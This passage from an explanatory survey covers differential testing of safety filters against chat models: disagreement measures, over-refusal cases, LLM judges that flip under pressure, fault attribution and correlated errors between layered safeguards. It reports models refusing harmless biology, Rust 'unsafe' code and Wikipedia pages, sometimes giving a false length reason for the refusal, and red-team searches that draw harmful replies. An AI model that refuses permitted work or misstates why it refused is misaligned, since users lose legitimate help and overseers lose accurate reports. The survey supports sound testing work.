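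Twelve chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it) and matched each model's reply to a point on the scale. The disagreement for request *x* among a set of models *M* is:

*D*(*x*, *M*) = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value's scores

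The standard deviation, *D*, measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Zhang and colleagues counted a *D* of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. With two models, that means a difference of at least 3 points. With twelve models, *D* tends to be higher when the models split into groups than when one model disagrees with the rest. If six models score 5 and six score 1, *D* is 2.0, but if eleven score 5 and one scores 0, *D* is only 1.4, which is below the threshold. The team therefore searched separately for requests on which only one model disagreed.

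More than 220,000 of the roughly 300,000 sufficiently distinct requests produced a significant difference between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced significant differences among most of them. The team designed every request to be difficult, so these rates are much higher than ordinary traffic would give.

#### Does disagreement reveal a faulty policy?

The team tested the replies of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three language models acted as judges, and the team counted a reply as a failure if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous. These are the results for 1,000 requests from each group:

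| Requests | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is more informative. When models give very different replies, it isn't surprising that at least one breaks a rule, but if all five do, the specification may leave no acceptable reply. Zhang and colleagues found such cases where someone asked for risky information that had legitimate research uses. Answering broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions".

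All five models failed on 0.7% of requests where the OpenAI models' disagreement scores were lowest and on 9.7% where the scores were highest. Even in the highest group, at least one model gave an acceptable reply to about nine requests in ten. For those requests, the specification may be clear enough, and some of the models may have followed it badly.

The judges agreed with each other only moderately (Fleiss's kappa 0.42), which adds uncertainty to the results. If one judge's objection had been enough to count as a failure, the failure rate in the top group would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%. In a blog post about the study, Zhang and colleagues add that the values came from conversations with Claude, that Claude models did most of the scoring, and that differences between models can also come from their training data.

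Some of the contradictions may no longer exist, because the team tested the April 2025 specification. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) say that OpenAI continues to revise the document, and they present the company's own tests of how well its models follow it. *SpecEval* takes a related approach for several developers. It generates prompts from individual statements in a specification and checks whether a developer's chat models satisfy the same developer's judge models. This is similar to checking a company's chat model against the company's own filter, though a judge that reads the whole specification has more information than most filters.

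### The filter behind some of the refusals

One of Zhang and colleagues' findings does involve a filter. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, two models of the same generation, disagreed strongly on 9,245 requests. Opus had refused many harmless requests about biology, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology, an ordinary university subject. The team attributes these differences mainly to a constitutional classifier, a filter that Anthropic ran with Opus and that placed particular emphasis on biological risks.

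The apparent difference between two chat models was therefore largely a difference between a chat model and a filter. Sonnet's answer suggests that the request was acceptable to a similar chat model, but only a run of Opus with the filter off would confirm the conflict. Zhang and colleagues don't describe such a run.

The finding also doesn't show how often the filter was wrong. The models that wrote the requests often refused to write about dangerous biology, so the collection contains few requests that the filter should have blocked. A filter could wrongly block many requests in this collection and still be right about most of what it blocks elsewhere. The models date from 2025, and Anthropic has since added fallback models.

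In another disagreement that looked much the same from the outside, a user asked for code that used "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is a standard technical term. Some of the larger chat models refused, while smaller versions recognised the request as harmless. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger models' safety training caused the refusals. If testers record only "refused", they will group the biology and Rust cases together, although the biology case probably calls for a change to a filter and the Rust case for a change to a chat model. Where the service identifies the component that refused, testers should record it with every reply.

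### Searching for kinds of request

Both approaches produce individual prompts that nobody may ever type word for word. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, instead search for categories of request in which a chat model often breaks one of 12 principles adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as a rule against encouraging illegal behaviour. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They tested seven chat models but no filters.

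They first trained two models on 1.4 million real user queries. One writes categories, and the other writes realistic queries that fit a category. The chat model answers 16 queries from each category, a reward model scores how badly each reply breaks the principle, and the average becomes the category's score. Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of finding categories with high scores:

- **Category-level reinforcement learning** trains the category writer on the scores. The query writer stays fixed, so its queries continue to resemble those of real users.
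- **Query-category iteration** keeps the five queries with the worst replies and asks a language model what they have in common. It then tests queries with all, some or none of those features and updates the five.

They compared both with random categories, allowing each method 102,400 queries. These are the average scores of the best categories for GPT-4.1 Mini, where higher means worse violations and scores are comparable only within a row:

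| Principle | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both searches clearly beat random sampling. Iteration also needed fewer queries to find good categories, which helps a tester who pays for every reply. The scores come from the same reward models that guided the search, so they share some of the circularity of Chen and colleagues' results. But Rahn and colleagues, unlike Chen and colleagues, print many of the queries and replies, so readers can see that the failures are real.

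To find surprising failures, the team also gave the lowest possible reward to queries that openly asked for bad behaviour. One remaining category was requests for lists of prison survival items, and GPT-4.1 Mini often responded by recommending illegal contraband. An input filter would have little reason to block such a request, and the chat model doesn't refuse it, so comparing the two would show agreement. A tester could catch this kind of failure only by including an output filter in the comparison.

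To search for conflicts, a tester could replace the method's reward with the share of queries on which a filter and a chat model disagree. Rahn and colleagues did not try this. Suppose the category is "The query asks about a medicine dose. The query asks for signs of an overdose. The query mentions a relative." If the two components disagree on 6 of 16 queries, the category scores 0.375. If removing the sentence about overdoses reduces the disagreements to 1 of 16, but removing the one about relatives leaves them at 6, the mention of an overdose probably causes the disagreement.

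A category of queries also helps a tester roughly estimate how many users a conflict might affect, whereas a single prompt gives no failure rate. If queries in the category made up 0.1% of traffic, a conflict rate of 0.375 would mean 375 conflicts per million requests. The tester would have to measure that rate on new queries, because a search tends to select categories whose first 16 queries happened to score unusually high.

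### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what the tester must have access to and in what they are likely to find:

| | Chen and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Rahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The chat model's hidden states and the filter's score | Replies | Replies |
| Scale | Training on eight high-end GPUs | More than 410,000 requests, 12 models | 102,400 queries per search |
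| Source of variety | Rewards for new wording, meaning and topics | Random pairs of values and three writing models | Categories drawn from real queries |
| Likely finds | Conflicts between a filter and a chat model, in both directions | Unclear policies and needless refusals | Ordinary requests that get bad replies |

A company that built its own chat model can read the model's hidden states. A customer who uses a hosted model usually can't, but could replace the probe with a classifier that labels each reply as an answer or a refusal. Chen and colleagues' prompt writer also learns the weaknesses of one filter and one chat model, so a tester may have to retrain it after an update to either. A collection like Zhang and colleagues' is expensive to create, since sending 300,000 requests to 12 models produces 3.6 million replies, but a tester can reuse it. Testing one filter and one chat model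 on the same requests would need only 300,000 replies and 300,000 filter scores.

Planned requests are probably the better place to start, because they need no training and show early whether the policy is clear enough to determine which verdict is right. A model trained to write requests is more useful later, once the obvious conflicts are gone and random or planned requests rarely expose new ones.

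As with fuzzing, an independent judge should check the prompts. *DDOR* (2026) searches for over-refusals in chat models. It builds new prompts from fragments that triggered earlier refusals and keeps only the prompts that several separate checks confirm are safe. Several checks take more work than one, but they make it less likely that a single judge's mistakes will account for many of the results.

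A search may still leave the tester with thousands of conflicts to read, and a language model can help find patterns in them. Two studies do this for differences between language models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) collects two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts, has a language model propose statements such as "Model A does X more", and then evaluates the statements on 500 other prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) typically bases each statement on 20 pairs of replies. A second language model then reads the statement and a new reply, without being told which model wrote the reply, and scores how well the reply fits one model or the other.

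A filter doesn't write replies, so a tester would have to show the language model prompts instead, perhaps 20, including some that caused a conflict and some that didn't. The language model might propose that the filter blocks questions that mention both a medicine and a family member. The tester could then check whether this predicts the filter's verdicts on prompts the language model hasn't seen. If it doesn't, the pattern was probably a coincidence in the original 20.

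## When two components conflict, which one is wrong and what should change?

When a filter blocks a request that a chat model answers, the tester knows that something is wrong but not where. The fault may lie in the filter, the chat model, the combination rule, the policy or the test itself, so it makes sense to check the test first.

### Diagnosing a conflict

The tester first repeats the request, because a chat model may refuse it only some of the time. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked chat models to repeat Wikipedia pages, and tested four of the pages 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time, "Abortion" 88 times (it evaded the other 12 requests), "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and "Skilled worker" never. A tester who tried "Anti-abortion movements" only once would have had a one-in-four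 chance of recording no refusal.

The next step is to compare what each component received. Dai and colleagues sent OpenAI's moderation filter the plain text of each page, but when a GPT model rejected a page as too long, they cut it to the first 19,000 characters and tried again. If the filter flagged a page that the model then repeated, the passage that triggered the flag could have been in the part they cut. A tester should save the exact text each component received, including standing instructions and attached files, and run both components on the same version.

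The tester then checks that the reply was a safety refusal. GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals. It refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, yet Dai and colleagues count more than 380 instances in which it repeated a longer page. A stated reason is therefore weak evidence of the actual cause. A better check is to send a harmless text of the same length. If the model repeats it, length was probably not the cause.

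The tester needs the policy only at this point. Someone who hasn't seen either verdict should read the request, find the rule that covers it and record what the system should do. For example, the moderation filter flagged a page describing the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. According to Dai and colleagues, OpenAI's description of the filter doesn't treat neutral accounts of violence as undesired. Under that rule, the filter was wrong, whatever the chat model did. If careful readers can't agree on which rule applies, the policy is at fault, and changing either component would be premature.

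Once the tester knows the right action, comparing it with each verdict shows whether the filter or the chat model erred. A fault in the rule that combines their verdicts is easier to miss. Suppose a developer built an input filter to mark every prompt that mentions an overdose. The filter marks the paracetamol question and the chat model answers it carefully, both as intended. The user still gets a block notice because the system treats every mark as a reason to block. The developer should change the system to check the reply when a prompt is marked, rather than retrain the filter.

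### Using a language model as the judge

People can't read thousands of conflicts quickly, so testers often ask a language model to apply the policy. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that superficial features of a reply can sway a model's judgement. They asked 11 language models which of two replies was safer. In one test, the replies were identical except that the second opened with a sentence apologising and saying the chatbot could not respond, so the right answer was a tie.

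GPT-4 Turbo picked the apologetic copy over the original by a net 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 83 points. Command R favored the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was close to neutral at 2 points. This sensitivity to apologies matters when components conflict because chat models sometimes announce a refusal and then give the requested content anyway.

The effects were smaller when the judges compared replies from two different chat models. Adding the apology to one model's replies changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29. Making replies longer without changing their meaning had little effect. Judges that agreed more with human labels weren't necessarily more robust, so checking judges only against human labels can miss the problem. Combining several judges reduced the effect of such features but didn't remove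 it.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and comparing two replies is a different task from deciding whether to allow a request. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine newer models as judges on borderline items chosen from 14 tasks, most of which involved safety, toxicity or political content. The researchers first repeated the same question, added a random string to the judge's instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. Averaged over these three tests, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

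Disagreement from the user had a much larger effect. One message claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 32.3% of yes-or-no verdicts and 22.0% of verdicts on a five-point scale. When another language model argued with the judge and adapted its arguments, 54.5% of yes-or-no verdicts and 44.5% of five-point verdicts had changed by the tenth message.

Between 56% and 63% of the verdict changes caused by scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those caused by the adaptive persuader. But a judge that was initially right on 65% of yes-or-no items and changed verdicts at random would also make 65% of its changes for the worse. The figures show that pressure is not a reliable way to correct a judge, but they are weaker evidence that it overturns correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones.

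Most tests ask a judge only once and don't argue with its verdict. But showing the judge the filter's written explanation gives it one side's argument, which may have a similar effect to arguing with it. Under pressure, yes-or-no verdicts tended to become stricter and five-point verdicts more permissive, so the answer format could also influence which component the judge marks as wrong.

*Jagged Judges* also offers a practical way to find unreliable verdicts, which is to check how strongly several judges agree. Agreement among the nine judges before any challenge correlated with how often verdicts on the item later changed, with an average magnitude of 0.59. The figure for one judge's consistency when asked repeatedly was 0.42. Asking several judges once is therefore probably more useful than asking one judge several times. A tester could accept unanimous verdicts after checking a sample,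 and send split ones to human reviewers.

Scripted challenges changed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts on a sample of ordinary items from one dataset than on the borderline items. Many conflicts between a filter and a chat model also involve borderline items, so the higher rates are probably the relevant ones. The researchers didn't test people under the same pressure, so the study can't show whether human reviewers would change their verdicts less often.

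#### Why the judge should be unrelated to both components

A judge that resembles the filter or the chat model is likely to repeat that component's mistakes. Suppose a filter has learned to treat any mention of an overdose as self-harm, and the judge was trained on the same labels. The judge will approve the filter's decision to block the paracetamol question, and the tester will change the chat model, which was working correctly. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also cite earlier findings that language models favour their own output when they act as judges.

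*Jagged Judges* gives indirect evidence on related models. Three of the nine models took turns as the adaptive persuader, and these are the shares of verdicts they changed:

| Persuader | Its own verdicts | Models from the same company | Models from other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 70% | 62% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 72% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 19% | 55% | 36% |

All three were more persuasive with models from their own company than with other companies' models, although Grok rarely changed its own verdicts. This measures persuasion, not bias in favour of a related component.

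A judge from another company isn't necessarily independent. Grok 4.1 Reasoning and GPT-5.2 had similar patterns of weakness across the kinds of pressure (a correlation of 0.86), while two of Google's Gemini models had quite different ones (0.32). It is safer to have people label a sample of conflicts and check whether the judge errs on the same ones as the filter or the chat model.

### Tracing faults through a longer chain

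A tester can run one filter and one chat model separately. Locating a fault is harder in a product that also has an output filter and a fallback model, because an early error changes what the later components receive. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) propose a way to estimate how much each component contributed to an error without knowing the right answers. They tested it on image systems, not on filters or chat models.

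SETA applies metamorphic testing to every component and records what each one received and produced. A run counts as a failure if any component breaks its metamorphic relation, the rule that its two results should follow. Each component's failure contribution, *FC*, is then:

*FC*ᵢ = failed runs in which component *i* broke its rule / all failed runs

Dividing each contribution by the total gives component *i* a share of the blame, *α*ᵢ:

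*α*ᵢ = *FC*ᵢ / Σⱼ *FC*ⱼ

Suppose a tester paraphrases 1,000 questions and at least one component changes its verdict on 100 of them. The filter changes its verdict on 70 of those and the chat model on 50, with both changing on 20. Their contributions are 0.7 and 0.5, so the filter gets 58% of the blame (0.7/1.2) and the chat model 42%.

The published algorithm needs a correction for systems with an input filter, because it also penalises a component that runs on one version of the input but not the other. If the filter allows the original paracetamol question and blocks the paraphrase, the chat model never receives the paraphrase. The algorithm would then penalise both components, though only the filter's verdict changed. The tester can avoid this by running the chat model on every version, including those the filter blocks.

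The main experiment used a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects near the track and passes signs and signals to specialised classifiers. Chowdhury and D'Souza added fog, snow, blur and other distortions to railway pictures. The detector had the highest blame score under all ten distortions they report. In fog, for example, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The formula should make the scores for each distortion add up to 1, but the totals range from about 0.10 to 1.05, so only the order of the scores is informative.

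A second experiment used three image classifiers whose accuracy the researchers could measure directly. SETA's estimates were within two percentage points of the actual accuracies, but it ranked the wrong classifier as the weakest. It estimated 81.33% and 81.74% for two classifiers whose actual accuracies were 80.00% and 79.84%. The method can find a large weakness, but it can't tell which of two components of similar quality is worse.

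Like other metamorphic tests, this one also misses a component that is consistently wrong. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that a component's verdict may often change when the system fails, even if the component didn't cause the failure. To test whether a component is the cause, a developer can correct its verdict by hand, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the system now does the right thing.

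### A fault inside the filter

Even if the filter is clearly at fault, the developer still has to find out which step failed. Some newer filters write out their reasoning before they label a text, and the label doesn't always follow from the reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this fault. In under-enforcement, the reasoning identifies a risk of harm but the filter labels the text safe. In over-enforcement, the reasoning supports a harmless reading but the filter labels the text unsafe.

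A filter could, for instance, describe the paracetamol question as an ordinary request for medical information and then label it harmful. Rewriting the policy wouldn't help, since the reasoning already applied it correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore give one score for whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly and another for whether the decision follows from the reasoning. A low score on the first suggests that the filter misinterpreted the policy, while a low score on the second suggests that it didn't base its decision on its reasoning.

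Their repair has two stages. In the first stage, they gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 a policy, a text and the correct verdict, and had it write an explanation. They trained a filter on the explanations that scored well on both steps. In the second stage, they identified the parts of the filter that contribute most to its reasoning and to its decision. They then trained the filter further, keeping the relationship between those parts close to what they had measured in consistent examples.

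These are the average results for the version with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.94 | 68.05 |
| First stage only | 81.10 | 80.78 |
| Both stages | 81.58 | 81.65 |

Most of the gain came from the first stage. Wang and colleagues report that the full method reduced both under-enforcement and over-enforcement, but a language model scored the consistency, so those results depend on how reliable its scores are. Consistency also differs from accuracy. An alternative training method, which taught the filter to prefer some outputs over others, scored higher on consistency for prompts (9.65 out of 10, against 9.36) but had a lower F1 (80.69).

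A filter's written reasoning is therefore a useful clue to how it reached its decision, but not proof. DeepSeek-R1 would be a poor judge of this filter's conflicts, even though different companies built the two models, because the filter learned from DeepSeek-R1's explanations.

### Choosing a repair

The diagnosis determines which repair makes sense, and each has a different cost:

| Repair | When it fits | Main cost |
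|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the policy | Reviewers can't agree on the right action | People must relabel the affected test prompts, and both components may need changes |
| Move the threshold | The filter usually scores harmful requests higher, but the cut-off is in the wrong place | No training, but verdicts change on other requests with similar scores |
| Retrain a component | It keeps misjudging one kind of request | New labels, computing time and a full retest |
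| Change the routing | Both verdicts are reasonable, but the system combines them badly | Extra delay and computing for each rerouted request, and possibly another component to test |
| Add human review | Mistakes are serious and cases are few | Staff time, and users have to wait |

Wang and colleagues used four high-end GPUs for their models, so retraining a small filter doesn't require a large data centre. Retesting the filter may take more resources than retraining it, because training that corrects its verdicts on medical questions can also change its verdicts on unrelated ones.

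Human review is hard to scale. If a service handles a million requests a day and its components disagree on 3% of them, reviewers would face 30,000 cases daily, or 1,000 hours of work at two minutes each. A company could let users appeal to a language model instead, but the results in *Jagged Judges* suggest that a persistent user could often persuade the model to change its verdict.

#### What happens when the threshold moves

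Suppose people have labelled 1,000 test prompts, of which the policy permits 900 and forbids 100. A filter makes these errors at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Permitted prompts blocked | Forbidden prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 of 900 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| 0.5 | 18 of 900 (2%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| 0.7 | 6 of 900 (0.7%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |

If the paracetamol question scores 0.4, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lets it through. This change also prevents 26 other over-refusals but lets through seven more harmful prompts. Raising the threshold again, to 0.7, prevents only 12 more over-refusals and lets through another 15 harmful prompts.

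The trade-off is very different in ordinary traffic, where forbidden requests are rarer. If they make up one request in 1,000, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 would prevent 29,970 over-refusals and add 70 misses per million requests. That is about 428 fewer over-refusals for each extra miss, compared with about four in the test set. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful the missed requests are and how many the chat model would refuse anyway. A developer can't judge this by looking only at the conflict that prompted the change.

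### Why copying removes conflicts but not errors

A quick way to eliminate conflicts is to train the chat model to refuse whatever the filter blocks and answer whatever it allows. However, the chat model then also learns the filter's mistakes.

Consider again the 10,000 prompts on which the filter alone blocked 100 and the chat model alone refused 200. Suppose the policy permits 80 of the first group and 50 of the second, and forbids the rest. If either component can reject a request, the system wrongly rejects 130 permitted requests but stops all 170 forbidden ones. If the chat model now copies the filter perfectly, the result is:

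| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 300 | 0 |
| Permitted requests rejected | 130 | 80 |
| Forbidden requests answered | 0 | 150 |

Users get 50 more useful answers, but also 150 harmful ones. Differential testing would no longer find those failures, since the two components now agree.

Training the filter to copy the chat model has the same problem in reverse. The developer should instead label the training examples with the verdict the policy requires, and correct only the component that was wrong. The developer should also keep some reviewed conflicts out of the training data, to check whether the component has learned the rule or only memorised the examples.

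### Retesting when the output varies

A repair can create new faults, so the tester reruns the prompts that caused conflicts, along with a sample of those on which the components agreed. To retest an output filter, the tester can reuse the chat model's saved replies if only the filter changed, but needs new ones if the chat model changed.

One successful run doesn't show that a chat model is fixed. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses three test outcomes instead of two: pass, fail and inconclusive. The tester sets the lowest acceptable success rate, *θ*, runs the same test *n* times and calculates a range of plausible values for the true success rate. With an observed rate *p̂*, the ends of that range are:

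(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. The test passes if the lower end of the confidence interval is at least *θ*, fails if the upper end is below *θ*, and is otherwise inconclusive. In Bhardwaj's example, the standard *θ* is 85% and the observed success rate is 90%. The lower end is about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, it is just above 85%, so the test passes.

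Strict standards need more runs than a tester might expect. If the chat model must answer the paracetamol question at least 95% of the time, answering in 20 runs out of 20 is inconclusive, because the lower end of the confidence interval is only 84%. The model would have to answer 73 times in a row to pass.

Comparing an old version with a new one takes even more runs. Bhardwaj's test counts the new version as worse, or a regression, only if the drop is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. His formula requires 215 runs of each version to detect a drop from 90% to 80% with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real drop. When testing against a fixed standard, a tester can use fewer runs by checking the evidence after each run and stopping once it is strong enough.

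Testing many prompts also produces more false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, 1,000 separate tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, could produce about 50. Bhardwaj uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many. He evaluated AgentAssay on AI agents that carry out tasks with tools, not on filters and chat models, but the rule for passing a test is standard statistics and applies to any repeated yes-or-no result, as long as the system stays the same throughout the runs.

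### Refusals that change without notice

Hosted chat models can violate that assumption. Dai and colleagues ran their 3,121 Wikipedia pages through GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek about every two weeks in the summer of 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and OpenAI's moderation filter showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and OpenAI announced neither change.

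These percentages are based on about ten pages per topic at most, and the rise on abortion consisted of two pages. Some of the change could be random, since the regular collection ran each page only once per round. The 100 repeat runs on GPT-4.1 make chance a less likely explanation for that model's increase on abortion. It had never refused "Anti-abortion movements" before, but now refused it 75% of the time. If the refusal rate had been 75% all along, the chance of seeing no refusals in even three earlier rounds would have been less than 2%.

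Dai and colleagues point to political events at the time, including a Texas bill on abortion medication, but they can't show that these caused the changes. For a tester, when a component changes matters more than why, because a change in only one component can create new conflicts in a product even if the product's developer has changed nothing.

A developer who relies on a hosted model can watch for this by running a fixed set of prompts on a schedule and saving the model version, date and verdicts. The set should include prompts on which the components used to disagree, borderline prompts on which they agree, and a few controls like "Skilled worker". If refusals rise on the controls too, the developer should first check for a fault in the test, such as a new message format that the refusal classifier misclassifies.

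## What does it show when the two agree?

In differential testing, people review only the inputs on which a filter and a chat model disagree. This works well if the two are rarely wrong on the same input. A low disagreement rate can't establish that, because it may mean that both components are accurate or that both make the same mistakes.

### How disagreement relates to error

Take a set of inputs for which the policy determines the right verdict. Let *e*₁ be the share that the filter gets wrong, *e*₂ the share that the chat model gets wrong, and *e*₁₂ the share that both get wrong. The filter alone is wrong on *e*₁ − *e*₁₂ of the inputs, and the chat model alone on *e*₂ − *e*₁₂. With only two possible verdicts, the components disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so the disagreement rate *d* is:

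*d* = (*e*₁ − *e*₁₂) + (*e*₂ − *e*₁₂) = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*e*₁₂

Suppose each component is wrong on 5% of 10,000 inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If most of their errors are shared, both might be wrong on 4%:

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only the filter is wrong | 475 | 100 |
| Only the chat model is wrong | 475 | 100 |
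| Both are wrong | 25 | 400 |
| Both are right | 9,025 | 9,400 |
| Disagreement rate | 9.5% | 2% |

The second pair disagrees much less often, but its shared errors are 16 times as common. If the developer reviewed every disagreement and repaired every fault it exposed, each component's error rate would fall from 5% to 0.25% in the first pair, but only to 4% in the second. The second pair's components would then agree on everything.

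If two components disagree on a fraction *d* of inputs, their average error rate must be at least *d*/2. For example, components that disagree on 2% of inputs have an average error rate of at least 1%. The disagreement rate sets no useful maximum, since both components could be wrong on every input where they agree.

Testers can learn more from the disagreement rate if they have labels for just one component. For example, if they know that the filter is wrong on 5% of inputs and that the two components disagree on 2%, the filter can be the only one in error on at most 2%. Both must therefore be wrong on at least 3% of inputs. If one component makes many errors, a low disagreement rate means that the other makes many of the same errors.

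### Errors found without the right answer

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for errors in decisions that people can't easily grade by searching for answers from one model that could not all be right. For example, rotating a chessboard with no pawns doesn't change who is winning if castling is no longer possible. Yet Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, sometimes rated the same position very differently after a rotation. When the team asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

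Like a conflict between a filter and a chat model, each contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. The chess program Leela rated a position and its mirror image almost identically in 99.6% of 400,000 cases, but a program that called every position a draw would have scored 100%. Fluri and colleagues accept this limit. They prefer checks in which every violation is a real error, even if those checks miss many errors.

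### Joint misses

The error rates above combine over-refusals with harmful requests that a component allows. If a system blocks a request whenever either component objects, a harmful request gets through only when both components miss it, and a search for disagreement won't find those cases. Chen and colleagues' method, for instance, gives a prompt no reward when the filter and the chat model agree, so a harmful prompt that both allow scores no higher than a harmless one. If all 10,000 inputs in the table were forbidden requests, the first pair would let 25 through and the second pair 400, but a search would find far more disagreements in the first pair.

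The usual case for using several safeguards assumes that their misses are independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the calculation, which multiplies the miss rates of all the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two safeguards with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ on the same inputs:

joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

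Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. When the misses are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the joint miss rate is the product of the individual rates. For the pair that jointly misses 4%, *ρ* is about 0.79. The second safeguard stops one in five of the harmful requests that the first would allow, but it would stop 19 in 20 if their misses were independent.

### Programs written separately

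Engineers tested the assumption of independence on ordinary software in the 1980s. Some safety systems ran two programs, written separately to do the same job, and compared the results. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention railway signals in the Gothenburg area that turned red if two programs disagreed. The signals resemble a system that blocks a request if either component flags it, and they offer no protection when both programs wrongly show green. Some engineers had also proposed using agreement as a test oracle, which meant running both programs on many cases and assuming the output was correct wherever they matched.

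Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another, extensively tested program.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But on 1,255 cases, more than one program failed. The paper's statistical test implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

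Some of the students made the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. These students checked for only one of the two. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and difficulty alone can produce many shared errors. Suppose 90% of forbidden requests are easy, and each component misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each component misses 41% of those. Overall, each misses 5%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both components miss the same request about 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times the 0.25% we would get by multiplying 5% by 5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against deliberate evasion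 and likewise found that differences in difficulty explained much of the correlation in errors.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of the multi-program approach criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The original paper reaches the fairly modest conclusion that separate programs may still improve reliability, but by less than a calculation that assumes independence predicts.

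Each of these programs produced 241 results per case, so if two programs failed on the same case, their results could still differ and reveal a problem. When a filter and a chat model can only allow or block, they always agree if both are wrong about the same case, so comparing their verdicts won't reveal the error.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which is another reason they can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance.

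Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more of their wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

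The 60% figure measures how often wrong answers match, so it doesn't directly give the rate of joint misses. Two wrong verdicts on the same request always match, so a filter developer needs to know how often both components are wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that comes closer to answering that question. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa but estimates chance agreement from the models' accuracy instead of from how often each model gives each verdict, so it needs labeled examples.

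For example, two independent components that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of allow-or-block verdicts. If they actually agree on 98%, the measure is (0.98 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.79.

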